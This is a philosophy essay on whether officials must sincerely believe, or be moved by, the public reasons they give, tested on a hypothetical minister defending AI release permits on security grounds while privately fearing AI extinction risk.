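# Must officials believe the public reasons they give? Sincerity in public reason and unstated motives in AI policy

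## Public reason and an official with an unstated reason

Public reason is the idea in political philosophy that laws need a justification which the people living under them can accept. It has roots in Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant, and its most influential modern version is John Rawls's. Most of the debate is about which reasons count, such as whether a legislator may defend a law by appealing to scripture. A smaller dispute is about officials who defend a law with a reason that nobody could call sectarian, but who think that reason weak or support the law for another reason they don't state. Philosophers who agree on much else about public reason disagree about whether such an official does wrong, and about what the wrong would be.

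### Why laws need a justification that others can accept

Law is coercive because the state will fine or imprison people who disobey it, even if they think the law is mistaken. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, starts from the observation that people under free institutions normally arrive at many conflicting outlooks, which he calls the fact of reasonable pluralism. Legal coercion would be easier to defend if careful people tended to agree about religion and morality, because the state could then act on what they agreed on.

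Rawls attributes the disagreement to what he calls the burdens of judgment, rather than to stupidity or selfishness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* sets out these ordinary obstacles to agreement. Evidence is complex and conflicting. People who accept the same considerations weigh them differently, concepts have unclear boundaries, and people's whole experience of life affects how they read a case. More argument or goodwill will not remove these obstacles, so a political theory has to allow for lasting disagreement.

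Rawls calls these outlooks comprehensive doctrines, by which he means religious, moral or philosophical views that cover much of life and that reasonable people may reject. Catholicism is one, and so is John Stuart Mill's ideal of individuality, which holds that people should critically examine their deepest ends. Rawls treats secular and religious doctrines alike, so an argument that some way of life is unworthy of human beings has the same status whether it is secular or theological.

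Rawls's objection to letting the majority impose its doctrine rests on a criterion of reciprocity. Whoever proposes terms of cooperation must believe that the other citizens, as free people and equals, could reasonably agree to those terms without being dominated or manipulated. It isn't enough that the others can follow the reasoning. Rawls gives the example of Michael Servetus, who could understand why Calvin wanted him dead when the authorities in Calvin's Geneva burned him for heresy.

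Other philosophers defend a similar requirement on different grounds. Charles Larmore derives it from respect for persons, because forcing people to conform by threats alone treats them as objects and ignores their capacity to reason. Gerald Gaus argues from everyday morality that it makes little sense to demand something of people, and to resent them for refusing, if they have no sufficient reason of their own to comply. Others appeal to civic friendship or justice. The choice of foundation has some bearing on sincerity, because a theorist who starts from respect has an obvious reason to examine how an official treats the audience, while one who starts from the acceptability of the rules can more easily assess them without considering the speaker.

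Some philosophers reject public reason altogether. Joseph Raz doubted that there is a stable position between actual consent, which no law will ever get from everybody, and truth. Almost nothing passes a test of what real people accept. But if the test is what suitably idealised people would accept, the theorist seems to be asking only whether the law is well founded, and the appeal to acceptance adds nothing. Defenders look for a moderate degree of idealisation, or deny that public reason was meant to substitute for consent. Someone who agrees with Raz can still think that officials should be honest, but will need grounds other than public reason.

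### Public justification and public reasons

Public justification means showing that each reasonable person subject to a law has sufficient reason to endorse it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, a law L is publicly justified within a public P exactly when every member i of P has some sufficient reason Rᵢ to endorse L. A sufficient reason is one that would justify the law on its own, which many good reasons would not. In the entry's example, everyone's shared concern for the poor is a reason for a new anti-poverty programme, but it does not justify the programme if another would reduce poverty more effectively.

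A public reason is a reason that all reasonable citizens can accept as relevant, whatever their religion or philosophy. Rawls takes several of his examples from the preamble to the United States Constitution, including justice, domestic tranquillity, the common defense and the general welfare. Citizens can accept a reason as relevant without finding it decisive. Two citizens can both care about the common defense, for example, and disagree about whether it justifies conscription.

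Under the encyclopedia's formula, a law can have a public justification that nobody has ever stated, because people can have a reason that no one has presented to them. Whether the law is acceptable is therefore a separate question from whether the official behaved well, since an official could argue in bad faith for a law that passes the test or honestly for one that fails it. Rawls connects the two questions more closely, partly by holding that people use power properly only if they sincerely believe their reasons are sufficient.

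### The duty of civility and the proviso

From this requirement on laws, Rawls also derives a duty for individuals, which he calls the duty of civility. *Duty of civility* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, quotes him as saying that on fundamental questions citizens and officials should "be able to explain to one another" how public values support what they advocate and vote for. Rawls says the duty is moral rather than legal, since a legal duty of this kind would be incompatible with freedom of speech.

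It applies only in what Rawls calls the public political forum, which consists of judges giving their decisions, officials (above all legislators and chief executives) speaking as officials, and candidates campaigning for office. In churches, universities, clubs and the media, people may argue from whatever premises they like. It also covers only constitutional essentials, such as voting rights and basic liberties, and matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income and wealth. On other questions, Rawls thought, legislators may vote on their comprehensive views. Kent Greenawalt doubts that anyone can draw this line, because so much ordinary legislation affects rights or resources. Larmore and others reject this limit and would require a public justification wherever the state uses force.

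In his later work, Rawls relaxed the duty with a condition he calls the proviso. Anyone may bring a comprehensive doctrine into political debate at any time, as long as proper public reasons follow in due course and are sufficient to support whatever the doctrine was meant to support. A senator may cite the parable of the Good Samaritan in support of a welfare bill if an argument from political values is also given. Rawls counts the abolitionists and the civil rights movement as having met the condition, despite their religious language. He does not specify how soon the public reasons must come or who must supply them, and says only that people must satisfy the proviso in good faith.

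The proviso was made for speakers who disclose deeper reasons than public reason requires. Rawls thinks that doing so is sometimes wise. In a dispute over public money for church schools, for instance, each side may come to doubt the other's commitment to the constitution, and both can settle the doubt by explaining openly what they believe. But the proviso permits this disclosure without requiring it, and doesn't directly address a speaker who offers the public reason and keeps quiet about the rest.

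### Why officials owe more than citizens

The duty of civility applies to everyone, but more strictly to officials and most strictly to judges. Ordinary citizens mostly vote for representatives, not particular laws. Rawls asks them to imagine themselves as legislators, consider which laws they could support with reasons others might accept, and repudiate officials who violate public reason. Officials use collective power directly, so a minister's bad reasons are much more likely to change a law than a single citizen's.

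A further argument concerns whose power officials use. *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty*, a paper on the reasons officials may offer, builds on Rawls's remark that political power belongs to free and equal citizens as a corporate body. An official holds a share of that power as a trustee, much as a manager holds other people's money. In the paper's example, Ada and Ben work in a grocery store they own together and take turns buying the stock. Ada comes back with several large boxes of ice cream and explains that she loves chocolate ice cream. Ben has a complaint even if he turns out to like what she bought, because she spent shared money as though it were hers. If she had told him that nearby customers like ice cream and the store would make a profit, he could have disagreed without feeling slighted.

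This is a good argument that officials owe reasons of a particular kind. It does not settle what to think of Ada if she bought the ice cream because she likes it but offers Ben the point about profit, and that point is sound.

Several philosophers would exempt ordinary citizens from the duty as Rawls states it. Some, including Gaus and Kevin Vallier, go further and hold that citizens, and perhaps even elected officials, may argue from whatever reasons they have. They rely on the design of institutions to prevent unjustified laws.

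### Consensus and convergence

That last disagreement stems from another, about whether a public justification has to consist of shared reasons. The consensus view holds that all reasonable citizens must be able to share the reasons that justify a law, though they need not all be moved by the same one. Albert may support a law for the sake of equal opportunity and Betty for the sake of religious freedom, so long as each can see that the other's reason is relevant. On the convergence view, unshared reasons can also justify a law. Albert's reason may come from his religion and Betty's from hers, and the law is publicly justified if each has sufficient reason to endorse it. The usual comparison is with a trade in which one person wants apples and the other wants bananas, and the exchange suits both although neither shares the other's reason. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*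 defends the convergence view but acknowledges that consensus is the majority position.

### The test case

The positions on sincerity are easier to tell apart when applied to the same official. Suppose a minister wants a rule requiring developers to get government permission before they release or export the most capable AI models. In speeches, at hearings and in the papers that accompany the bill, the minister gives only the security reason, which is that the rule keeps dangerous AI capabilities from hostile states, criminals and terrorists. The minister also has an extinction reason, which is that advanced AI might escape human control and kill everyone. This reason first brought the minister to the issue, but the minister does not mention it.

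The security reason is about as clear a public reason as one could find. The common defense is on Rawls's own list, and a Catholic and an atheist can both see why it matters. So if the minister has done something wrong, the fault does not lie in the kind of reason the minister offered. (Whether the extinction reason is also a public reason is a separate question, which has its own section below.)

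The case assumes that the duty of public reason applies to the minister, which is open to argument. Rawls limits the scope of public reason, and the duty may not cover a permit for releasing software, which looks more like ordinary legislation than a constitutional essential. But if publishing a model counts as a form of expression, the rule touches a basic liberty. On the wider view of scope, the pen­alties behind the rule are enough for the duty to apply.

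What the minister thinks of the security reason can vary, and it makes a difference. There are four versions.

1. The minister thinks the security reason sufficient and would back the rule on that reason alone. Fear of extinction explains how the minister came to care about AI, but the support for this rule would survive without it.
2. The minister thinks the security reason sufficient but would not have acted on it alone. Many laws would be justified that a given politician never lifts a finger for, and without the fear of extinction this would have been one of them.
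3. The minister thinks the security reason real but too weak to justify the rule alone. Perhaps hostile states would have comparable models within months anyway, and a short delay is not worth what the rule costs developers. In the minister's own mind, the extinction reason makes up the difference.
4. The minister does not believe the security reason. Perhaps the minister expects hostile states to build or steal whatever they want, rule or no rule, and uses the argument because it wins votes.

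The public hears the same words and gets the same rule in every version. Versions 1 and 2 differ only in motive, since both ministers believe that what they say justifies the rule. In version 3 the minister does not believe this, but may still believe each statement about hostile states and terrorists. In version 4 the minister does not believe those statements either.

The minister does not mention extinction in any of the four versions, so anyone who thinks that officials must disclose their real concerns will object to version 1 as well. How good the security reason is also does not depend on the minister's opinion of it. The minister in version 4 could be wrong about hostile states, and then the security reason would justify the rule even though the minister privately dismisses it.

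Each of the later sections on a position ends with that position's verdict on the four versions.

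## The view that officials must believe their reasons are sufficient

Enrico Zoffoli's *The role of public reason's principle of sincerity* quotes a passage in which Rawls sets two conditions for using political power properly. People must sincerely think that the reasons they would offer for their political actions are sufficient, and they must reasonably expect that other citizens could accept those reasons. A zealot who thinks scripture is a sufficient reason for a law meets the first condition but not the second. The minister in version 4 of the test case meets only the second, by offering a reason that anyone could accept but the minister doesn't believe.

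An official can believe each fact in a speech, as the minister in version 3 may, and still not meet the first condition. But Rawls asks only for sufficient reasons, so an official may have others and not mention them. Because he writes of reasons that people "would" offer, his clause covers a legislator who votes in silence, but it doesn't settle whether an official who has a sufficient reason may withhold it and state a different one.

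Micah Schwartzman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, worked out a more exact version of this view, at first only for judges. In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), he argues that judges have a duty to believe the reasons they give in their opinions, but that this duty does not require them to tell the public everything.

### Sincerity and candour

Schwartzman starts with a simple definition of sincerity, on which a speaker is sincere exactly when they meant to say what they said and believe it. The first condition accounts for slips of the tongue. Someone who admires Justice X and despises Justice Y, but mixes up their names in a heated argument, says something they don't believe without being insincere.

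Under this definition, a minister who has some doubts about the security reason but thinks it is probably right can state it sincerely. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire described a more demanding sincerity, a mind free of reservation and inner conflict, which Schwartzman sets aside as a separate matter. As Zoffoli notes, sincerity under the definition depends on what people actually believe, not on what they would believe if they thought carefully. This is a weakness when the speakers are politicians, who have strong incentives to persuade themselves. A minister who wants the rule because of the extinction reason may come to find the security reason more convincing than it is, and would still count as sincere when giving it.

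Candour concerns what a speaker leaves out. Schwartzman distinguishes two senses of the word. In the first, judges are candid if they give enough information to avoid knowingly misleading anyone about the decision. In the second, they are candid only if they disclose everything they believe is relevant to it.

He illustrates the gap between sincerity and candour with a story about St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when persecutors rowing the other way asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he answered, and rowed past them. Athanasius said only what he believed, so he was sincere by the definition. He was not candid in either sense, because he knew his answer would mislead them.

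Some philosophers doubt that misleading people is any better than lying to them. Newey argues in *Political deception* that both are wrong because the speaker tries to produce a false belief. He would judge speakers by what a reasonable and fully informed observer would think they were inviting the audience to believe. One of his examples comes from the Hutton Inquiry into the death in 2003 of David Kelly, a British government weapons adviser. The Ministry of Defence had told its press officers what to say if journalists asked whether the prime minister's office was involved in an announcement. They were to reply that the ministry had made the decision to issue a statement. Most people would take that as a no, but evidence to the inquiry showed that the office had been involved.

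### From having a reason to believing it

Schwartzman builds his principle in stages. Let J be a judge, D a decision and R a reason. Each line states a necessary condition for D to be legitimate.

1. J has a reason R that is in fact sufficient to justify D.
2. J has such a reason and tells the people governed by D what it is.
3. J believes that R is sufficient to justify D, and tells those people what R is.
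4. J does this, and puts forward in public only reasons that J believes sufficient.

The starting condition does not require the reason to be the best available, and at this stage J need not state it. A trial judge who says only "overruled" meets this condition if there is a ground for the ruling. The argument from coercion and respect that public reason theorists apply to laws also supports this condition. It is stronger in court, where many people did not choose to be.

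The requirement to publish the reason rests partly on the same respect and partly on the fact that judges make mistakes, which others can't catch in a reason they haven't seen. Schwartzman expects publication to improve decisions in several ways. Judges who anticipate criticism take more care, and writing out an argument exposes its gaps. Critics can catch plain errors and prejudice. People with information that the court lacks learn that it is relevant and come forward. Objections may also succeed on appeal or in a later case.

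The condition becomes a requirement of sincerity when it changes from having a sufficient reason to believing that one has it. J can only use his own judgment to decide whether R is sufficient, so the most anyone can ask is that he offer what he believes to be sufficient. The final clause prevents J from stating one reason he believes alongside several he doesn't. He may still discuss arguments he thinks inadequate, as long as he doesn't present them as his own.

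Read literally, that clause would forbid ordinary cumulative arguments, in which no single reason is sufficient but several together are. On the sensible reading, R can be a set of reasons, and J must believe that the set he states is sufficient. The minister in version 3 could then speak sincerely by giving both the security and extinction reasons, but not by giving the security reason alone.

### The judge with a second-choice reason

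Schwartzman's main example has much the same structure as version 1. Three appeal judges, J, K and L, agree on the outcome of a case. J believes two reasons, R1 and R2, would each justify the outcome alone. He prefers R1, which would extend the law in a direction he likes. K and L think R1 is legally wrong but accept R2. J therefore writes a unanimous opinion based on R2 and leaves R1 out.

J is sincere, because he believes that R2 is sufficient. He is also candid in the sense of not misleading anyone, since R2 is the basis of the court's judgment. He has not disclosed everything relevant, but Schwartzman thinks that he has still done his job. J has given the parties a reason that he believes justifies the outcome and that he thinks they can reasonably accept, so they have no complaint about the other reason.

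If the extinction reason is R1 and the security reason is R2, the minister in version 1 looks a lot like J. The resemblance is closest if the minister's cabinet colleagues dismiss talk of extinction and support the rule for the sake of security, because the security reason is then the government's reason, as R2 is the court's. It is weaker if the minister has no such colleagues and expects the extinction reason to sound odd in public. J's silence makes a joint decision possible, and K and L have at least heard R1 and had the chance to say what is wrong with it, whereas the minister may never have exposed the extinction reason to criticism.

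In a talk on the paper, Schwartzman applied the principle to an episode from a biography of the US Supreme Court justice Lewis Powell. While Justice Harry Blackmun spent months deciding which side to join in *Bakke*, a case about affirmative action in university admissions, he wrote the opinion in a tax case. Powell agreed with the outcome, but said privately that he would have fired a junior lawyer at his old firm for such work. He joined the opinion anyway, and told a clerk, "we don't want to upset Harry in Bakke". If Powell thought Blackmun's reasoning was sufficient but would have preferred other grounds, Schwartzman counts him as sincere, though not fully candid. If Powell rejected the reasoning, he violated the duty.

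The public would have read the same opinion either way. Officials can therefore apply the principle to themselves more easily than outsiders can, since outsiders need evidence such as a diary, a leak or a remark to a clerk. This doesn't refute the principle, because many moral duties concern things that other people can't check.

### Golding's objection

The legal philosopher Martin Golding thought that a judge's beliefs do not affect whether a decision is justified. He wrote that it would be unfortunate if judges did not sincerely hold the reasons they give, but that justifiability "depends on how well the decision is reasoned". An argument is equally good whether or not the person presenting it believes it, so the security reason could still justify the rule in version 4.

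Schwartzman accepts that judges can give a sufficient reason without believing it, and can sincerely give one that is insufficient. He still thinks judges should have to believe their reasons. One of his arguments is that people are more likely to give sufficient reasons when they believe those reasons are sufficient. Nobody can apply the standard of sufficiency with certainty, but a fallible person can help meet it by being sincere.

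This is plausible as a generalisation, but it has exceptions. An official who picks arguments to persuade well-informed opponents may produce better ones than an official who says whatever they personally find convincing. Likelihood also matters less once other people can examine the argument. If independent analysts have checked the security reason and found it sound, the minister's disbelief is at most a hint that they should look again. An argument about likelihood is too weak to support Schwartzman's view that a decision is illegitimate if the judge did not believe the reason given for it.

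The argument is stronger for ministers than for judges in one respect. Readers can assess a legal opinion mostly from what it contains, but the evidence for a security claim is often secret, so the public relies on the minister's word. If a minister who has read the intelligence thinks that hostile states will get these models regardless, that view is evidence, and the minister conceals it in the speech.

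Schwartzman's other argument is that when officials state reasons they don't believe sufficient, nobody can examine the actual grounds of their decisions. Suppose that in Version 3, critics prove that hostile states will have comparable models within months. The minister already believes this and still supports the rule because of a forecast about loss of control. Nobody has had occasion to discuss that forecast, so any mistake in it goes uncorrected.

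Golding could rightly reply that the critics have still tested the security reason, which is all they need to do to assess the rule. But the same minister may also write the detailed regulations and decide how strictly to enforce them, on grounds that nobody has tested. According to a University of Virginia profile, *Micah J. Schwartzman*, Schwartzman also thinks insincere officials disrespect the people they govern. This objection doesn't depend on whether the officials' argument was good.

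Zoffoli partly agrees with Golding. He thinks sincerity is desirable but not a strict requirement of public reason. He worries that a theory centred on what people actually believe will give weight to badly grounded beliefs, when the purpose of justification is to find good reasons.

Much of this dispute goes away if Golding's standard applies to the law and Schwartzman's to the person. This separation is easier to accept for legislation than for court judgments, because a bill needs many people's votes. If the minister in version 4 persuades three hundred legislators, who all sincerely believe the security reason, it would be strange to call the law illegitimate because its sponsor did not believe it, though we could still say that the sponsor deceived them.

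### From judges to citizens and other officials

Schwartzman extended the duty to citizens and public officials generally in *The Sincerity of Public Reason*, which he circulated in January 2010 and published in 2011. He was answering the objection that public reason permits and perhaps encourages insincerity. If only some reasons are admissible, people whose real reasons are inadmissible have a motive to invent others. He proposed a principle of sincere public justification, under which people must base their justifications on shared reasons, present them in public and mean them. He defended it against a stricter principle that adds a demanding test of motive, and against a looser one that requires only "private sincerity".

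The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a requirement that is also looser than his. Some theorists ask people to support only those rules they sincerely believe can be justified by shared considerations. This requirement doesn't restrict what people say in a rule's defence. If the extinction reason counts as a public reason, the minister in version 3 meets the requirement without stating every reason, because the minister thinks that public reasons taken together justify the rule. Schwartzman's case for publicity explains the problem with this, which is that nobody else can criticise a justification the minister keeps private.

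In Rawls's ideal, officials also argue from the political conception of justice that they themselves regard as most reasonable. An official who argues from another conception because it is more popular falls short of this ideal.

### Whether the principle asks too much or too little

Some critics think that the principle would make joint decisions too hard. Suppose K writes an opinion that gives two reasons, R3 and R4, and J accepts R3 but thinks R4 is wrong. Under the principle, J must either ask K to remove R4 or write a separate opinion. Legal scholars such as Scott Idleman fear that courts that worked this way would lose collegiality and public respect. Schwartzman replies that judges may not trade away a duty they owe to the people they govern, except in extraordinary circumstances. He also thinks the predicted harms are speculative. In some countries each judge routinely gives a separate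 opinion, and the law there is stable. The US Supreme Court was unanimous in *Brown v. Board of Education*, its 1954 decision against school segregation, and the decision still met massive resistance in the South.

The complaint is stronger for ministers, because a government bill usually comes with arguments from people who agree on little else. If the papers that accompany the AI rule also include a claim that it will create jobs, and the minister thinks this is nonsense, the minister may not repeat the claim as a reason for the rule. But the minister may still present the bill, and may say that some colleagues value it for the jobs. Schwartzman also defends reasoning from conjecture, in which a speaker argues from other people's beliefs without claiming to share them. Politicians can therefore usually comply with the principle by staying silent about arguments they think are bad.

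Other critics go further and would require judges to give the best reasons they have. They think a judge who settles for R2 while believing R1 is better has put politics before principle. Schwartzman has some sympathy with this view but replies that it would rule out principled compromise. J, K and L disagree about the best reason but agree on a sufficient one, so everyone still has a justification. The objection is even weaker against ministers, because it assumes that compromise is a job for the branches of government other than the courts.

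### Whether scrutiny requires the minister to mention extinction

Schwartzman's argument about scrutiny may condemn more than he intends. If undisclosed grounds are bad because nobody can test them, then version 1 has the same fault as version 3, since the minister withholds the extinction reason in both. And if the minister in version 1 also thinks the extinction reason is sufficient on its own, critics who refuted the security reason would not change the minister's mind about the rule.

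Schwartzman grants that the value of scrutiny gives some support to full disclosure, because a judge who mentions R1 in a separate concurring opinion lets others examine another path the law might take. But he calls complete candour supererogatory at most, meaning that it may be admirable but goes beyond duty. Among other grounds, he doubts that anyone could disclose everything relevant, and he notes that judges who tried might fill their opinions with abuse of their colleagues. Neither point excuses leaving out one large reason that the minister could state in a sentence.

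His better argument is that officials owe people a sufficient reason, and the minister in version 1 has given one that the minister believes is sufficient. Critics can test that reason, and if it holds up, the rule has the justification it needs. If it fails and the minister comes to agree that it does, the case becomes version 3, where the minister can no longer sincerely defend the rule on security alone. The scrutiny argument therefore supports a conditional duty. The minister may keep quiet about extinction while the security reason holds up, but must disclose the extinction reason or drop the rule if the security reason fails. A minister whose first security argument failed and who then went looking for another would give the public good reason to be suspicious.

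This permission assumes that the security reason explains the whole rule, but it may explain only some of a law's provisions. Worry about terrorists and hostile states may well justify requiring a permit to release or export a model. It is a less obvious reason to control what developers do with a model they keep in-house, which someone afraid of losing control of AI would also want to regulate. Suppose the minister adds a clause on in-house use because of that fear, and defends it as a security measure despite thinking the security case for it is too weak. The minister is then insincere about that clause, though sincere about the bill in general. Applying the sincerity principle to each provision separately would bring much of the extinction reason into the open without a general duty of full disclosure.

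The minister must also avoid misleading people, which Schwartzman does treat as a duty. Whether silence misleads depends on what listeners already assume. Weithman (2025), in *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth*, cites Rawls's remark that when citizens explain their votes by political values, everyone understands that their comprehensive doctrines provide further backing. When a bishop defends a welfare bill on grounds of equal opportunity, for example, few listeners suppose that the bishop has no religious reasons for supporting it.

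This protection does not cover the extinction reason so easily. That reason is a prediction about the technology the rule regulates, and someone who hears a minister talk only about terrorists may never guess that the minister also fears extinction. Silence will mislead few people if the minister's fears are well known from earlier speeches. But if they are not, and a journalist asks whether such fears played any part, replying that the rule is about hostile states would be much like the Ministry of Defence's answer and would fail Newey's test.

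### Verdicts on the four versions

On Schwartzman's view, the ministers in versions 1 and 2 are both sincere, because they believe that the security reason is sufficient and state it in public. The minister in version 2 would not have acted on that reason alone, but Schwartzman does not require this, since he rejects the stricter principle about motive. Neither minister is candid in the sense of full disclosure, which Schwartzman treats as optional. Whether they mislead people depends on what the public already knows and on how they answer questions. The minister in version 2 is more likely to mislead, because listeners naturally assume that a minister's stated reason is what led to the bill.

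Version 3 fails, even if the minister believes every sentence in the speech. In a footnote, Schwartzman discusses a closely parallel case in which K and L believe that R3 and R4 are both necessary to justify their decision, but offer to drop R4 if J will join them. He says that they give up sincerity for the sake of unanimity. The minister has likewise dropped a reason that they think is needed to justify the rule. To comply, the minister could state both reasons or propose a milder rule that the security reason alone would justify.

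Version 4 also fails, for a simpler reason. The minister makes claims about hostile states without believing them, which is insincere by the basic definition, whether or not officials must also believe their reasons are sufficient.

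## The view that the stated reason must also be the motive

Schwartzman's principle is about what officials believe. On a stricter view, the reason they state must also be what motivates them. The minister in version 2 believes that the security reason justifies the rule but would not have taken up the subject without the fear of extinction, and so may be at fault on the stricter view. The philosopher Robert Audi defended such a view in his work on religion in politics, and the political scientist Michael Neblo later defended a similar one on different grounds.

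### Audi's two principles

Audi (1993), in *The Place of Religious Argument in a Free and Democratic Society*, begins with the resentment people feel when the state coerces them on grounds they cannot share. He thinks the state may make people do only what they would do if they were fully rational and well informed. People who would need a private revelation to see the reason for a law will tend to resent it, even if the law is right.

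He proposes two principles to prevent this. Under the principle of secular rationale, people should not advocate or support a law that restricts conduct unless they have, and are willing to offer, an adequate secular reason for it. A secular reason is one whose force does not depend on God's existence, on theology or on the word of a religious authority. The principle of secular motivation also requires that an adequate secular reason be enough to motivate them.

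Audi adds the motivation principle because a secular argument can hide a religious purpose. Suppose a group has religious reasons for wanting the law to require circumcision, but cites statistics about cervical cancer among the wives of uncircumcised men. If the statistics don't convince the group itself, Audi says, those statistics "cloak the underlying religious motivation".

Audi gives a subtler case in *Religious Values, Political Action, and Civic Discourse* (2000). Some people argue that the law should forbid all assisted suicide because there is no clear line between cooperating with a considered wish to die and pushing a weakened patient into dying. This argument is secular and may be a good one. But some people who make it are moved entirely by the belief that life is God's gift, and would not find the argument convincing otherwise. If the argument is adequate, they satisfy the rationale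 principle but violate the motivation principle. Anderson (2006), in *The Paradox of Public Secularism*, calls a secular argument used this way a "screen". Audi applies the same standard to hostility to religion. Someone who gives a sound scientific argument for keeping creationism out of science classes, but only wants to discredit a faith, also violates the motivation principle.

Both principles describe civic virtue and do not restrict people's legal or moral rights. The obligations they state are prima facie, meaning that other considerations can outweigh them. For instance, voters need not explain their choice if they would be harmed by certain people learning whom they supported. Audi puts the burden of proof on whoever claims such an exception. He considers the motivation principle the less important of the two.

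### Mixed motives

Few people act for only one reason, so Audi has to say how much work the secular reason must do. By his definition, a set of secular reasons is motivationally sufficient when two conditions hold:

(a) the set explains why the person acts; and

(b) the person would still act on it if their other reasons disappeared and everything else stayed the same.

This leaves plenty of room for religion. A legislator who opposes assisted suicide for both religious and secular reasons passes if the secular ones would have been enough on their own. The religious reasons may move the legislator more strongly, and the legislator may think them more important, as long as they aren't necessary.

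Audi points out that a reason you believe would move you may not actually do so. Under Schwartzman's test, ministers assess an argument by asking whether they think the security reason is sufficient, whereas under Audi's they predict whether it would have moved them, and they could easily get that wrong.

### Neblo's free-rider argument

In the draft paper *Motive Matters*, Neblo (2014) calls for more ad hominem arguments in politics, starting from a worry about Rawls. Neblo imagines a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people. Reasonable people oppose the policy too, so the man can borrow their arguments. Nothing he says in public violates public reason, even though he would oppose the policy less strongly, or not at all, without the dislike.

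Neblo distinguishes two constraints that might rule this out. Under the weak constraint, speakers must believe that the reasons they offer do not depend on a comprehensive doctrine, that others could reasonably see this, and that someone could reasonably give those reasons significant weight. Speakers need not find the reasons decisive themselves. Neblo thinks most of Rawls's formulations require little more than this, although Rawls's remark that people must sincerely think their reasons sufficient seems to require more.

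Under the strong constraint, people must ask what they would judge best if they set their comprehensive doctrine aside. They must follow that answer even if it differs from their judgment all things considered and they believe a reasonable person could reach the other conclusion from public reasons. For example, a legislator whose faith condemns embryo research but who would favour it on public reasons alone must vote for it, however respectable the secular arguments against it are.

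The case for the strong constraint is that without it public reason would hardly restrict anyone. It runs roughly as follows.

1. On almost every issue that reaches the national agenda, reasonable people can disagree, so each side has some plausible public rationale available.
2. Under the weak constraint, people can therefore decide what they want on any grounds at all and then choose a rationale.
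3. Everyone benefits if others restrain themselves, but each group does better still if it escapes the restraint without being noticed.
4. So people have an incentive to cheat, much as they do with taxes, and public reason ends up changing what they say without changing which laws they pass.

Neblo cites research by Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro, who found that politicians often settle on a policy first and then use polls to choose the most effective argument for it. He also describes Alabama's constitutional convention of 1901, where delegates said openly that they wanted to establish white supremacy and took the vote away from people convicted of certain crimes to exclude black voters. The US Supreme Court struck the provision down in 1985. By Neblo's account, legislators soon debated similar measures, this time giving only acceptable reasons, and even more people lost the vote.

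The argument is convincing against the weak constraint. It less clearly supports a test of motive, because Schwartzman's principle would also stop people from using whatever plausible rationale came to hand. They would have to believe it sufficient, and many of Neblo's cheats don't. A test of motive adds some protection against self-deception, which Schwartzman's definition of sincerity allows. Neblo stresses that the insincerity he has in mind need not be conscious. A minister who would never have seriously considered the security reason without another motive has grounds to distrust their own belief in it.

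### Whether people can know what moves them

Paul Weithman questioned how feasible it is even to try to follow the rationale principle. The motivation principle is harder to follow because people often don't know why they do things. In *Christian Morality and Public Law*, the Baptist theologian Albert Mohler makes a version of this objection about religious believers, arguing that people can't know what they would think about a policy if they lacked the belief that centrally motivates them. A devout person would be a different person without belief in God, and it is hard to say how that person would vote.

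Audi replies that he asks only for a conscientious effort. People should list their significant reasons for each option. If any of them is religious, they should imagine having each reason on its own and ask whether it would persuade them. He thinks their opponents will usually be glad to point out what they overlook in themselves, and that an honest mistake is largely excusable. He adds that we face the same difficulty in identifying motives whenever we praise or blame anyone, since we don't give people moral credit for doing their duty out of selfishness.

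This is a fair defence of the principle as advice to individuals, but it gives less support to using the principle against other people, as Neblo wants to do. He admits that the public is bad at detecting deception and that accusations of insincerity can themselves be insincere, but he denies that we would need polygraphs. He argues that journalists and opponents already question motives, sometimes to good effect, and that deciding whether a Klan leader means his slogan about equal rights may be easier than deciding which doctrines are reasonable. He compares the problem to tax evasion. Most people pay their taxes even though they are unlikely to be caught if they don't, because they expect others to pay, and moderate policing is enough to sustain that expectation. The comparison is optimistic, because motives are harder to check than receipts. Politicians would also get better at describing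 their motives attractively if their careers depended on having the right ones.

Mohler's objection has much less force against the minister. The fear of extinction is a forecast, and people can give up a forecast without becoming someone else. The minister can imagine being persuaded that AI systems will stay under control and ask whether the rule would still seem worth the trouble. But if the fear led the minister to read the intelligence reports, a minister who had never felt it might know nothing about the security reason. Audi's condition (b) keeps everything else the same, so the minister should imagine losing the fear now and keeping the knowledge.

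### When either reason would have been enough

In version 1, the security reason would have been enough on its own, and perhaps the extinction reason would have been too. Philosophers call such a decision overdetermined. The minister would fail a crude test of motive that requires the stated reason to have made the difference, because the decision would have been the same without the security reason.

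Neither Audi nor Neblo uses the crude test. Audi requires the secular reason to be enough to motivate someone, but allows that another reason might have been enough too. Neblo applies his argument only to decisions that would have gone the other way if people had relied on arguments they were sincerely committed to. When a majority sincerely accepts the public reasons but also has unacceptable ones, he thinks the majority shows a kind of respect by mentioning only the public ones.

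Condition (a), that the reason must explain the action, still faces a difficulty. Suppose the minister acts out of fear and never thinks about the security reason, but would take the same action for that reason if the fear went away. This satisfies (b) but arguably not (a), because a reason the minister has not yet acted on does not explain the action. It is hard to see why the public should care whether a reason that satisfies (b) also satisfies (a).

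A more practical worry is that everyone will claim to be in version 1. Nobody can observe what a minister would have done without the fear, so the exemption is easy to abuse. Neblo responds by looking for inconsistency. He imagines a farmer who opposes government programmes because the state should not micromanage the economy, but supports ethanol subsidies, from which he benefits, for the sake of the environment. The two positions are logically compatible, but together they make one doubt that the principle is why he opposes the other programmes. Similarly, we could ask whether a minister who talks about terrorists also supports security measures that would do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

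### Whether motives matter to the law

The most common objection to the motivation principle extends Golding's point about judges from beliefs to motives. It holds that people's motives reflect on their character but have no bearing on whether a law is legitimate. The principle can also have perverse results. Suppose security grounds fully justify the AI rule, but only people who fear extinction care enough to work to pass it. If they all held back because they had the wrong motive, the public would lose a good law.

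Audi concedes much of this. He agrees that people act within their rights when they advocate a law with an adequate secular reason that doesn't move them. He thinks they only fall short of civic virtue, as someone can, for Kant, do what duty requires without acting from duty. He also thinks that listeners notice motives. Just as the same note sounds different on different instruments, the same words can sound different from different speakers, and people accept or reject what others say partly because of how they say it. Since his obligations are only prima facie, he could add that the value of a badly needed law may outweigh a flaw in its sponsor's motives. These replies are reasonable, but they leave him with a principle about good citizens that has little to do with whether a law is publicly justified.

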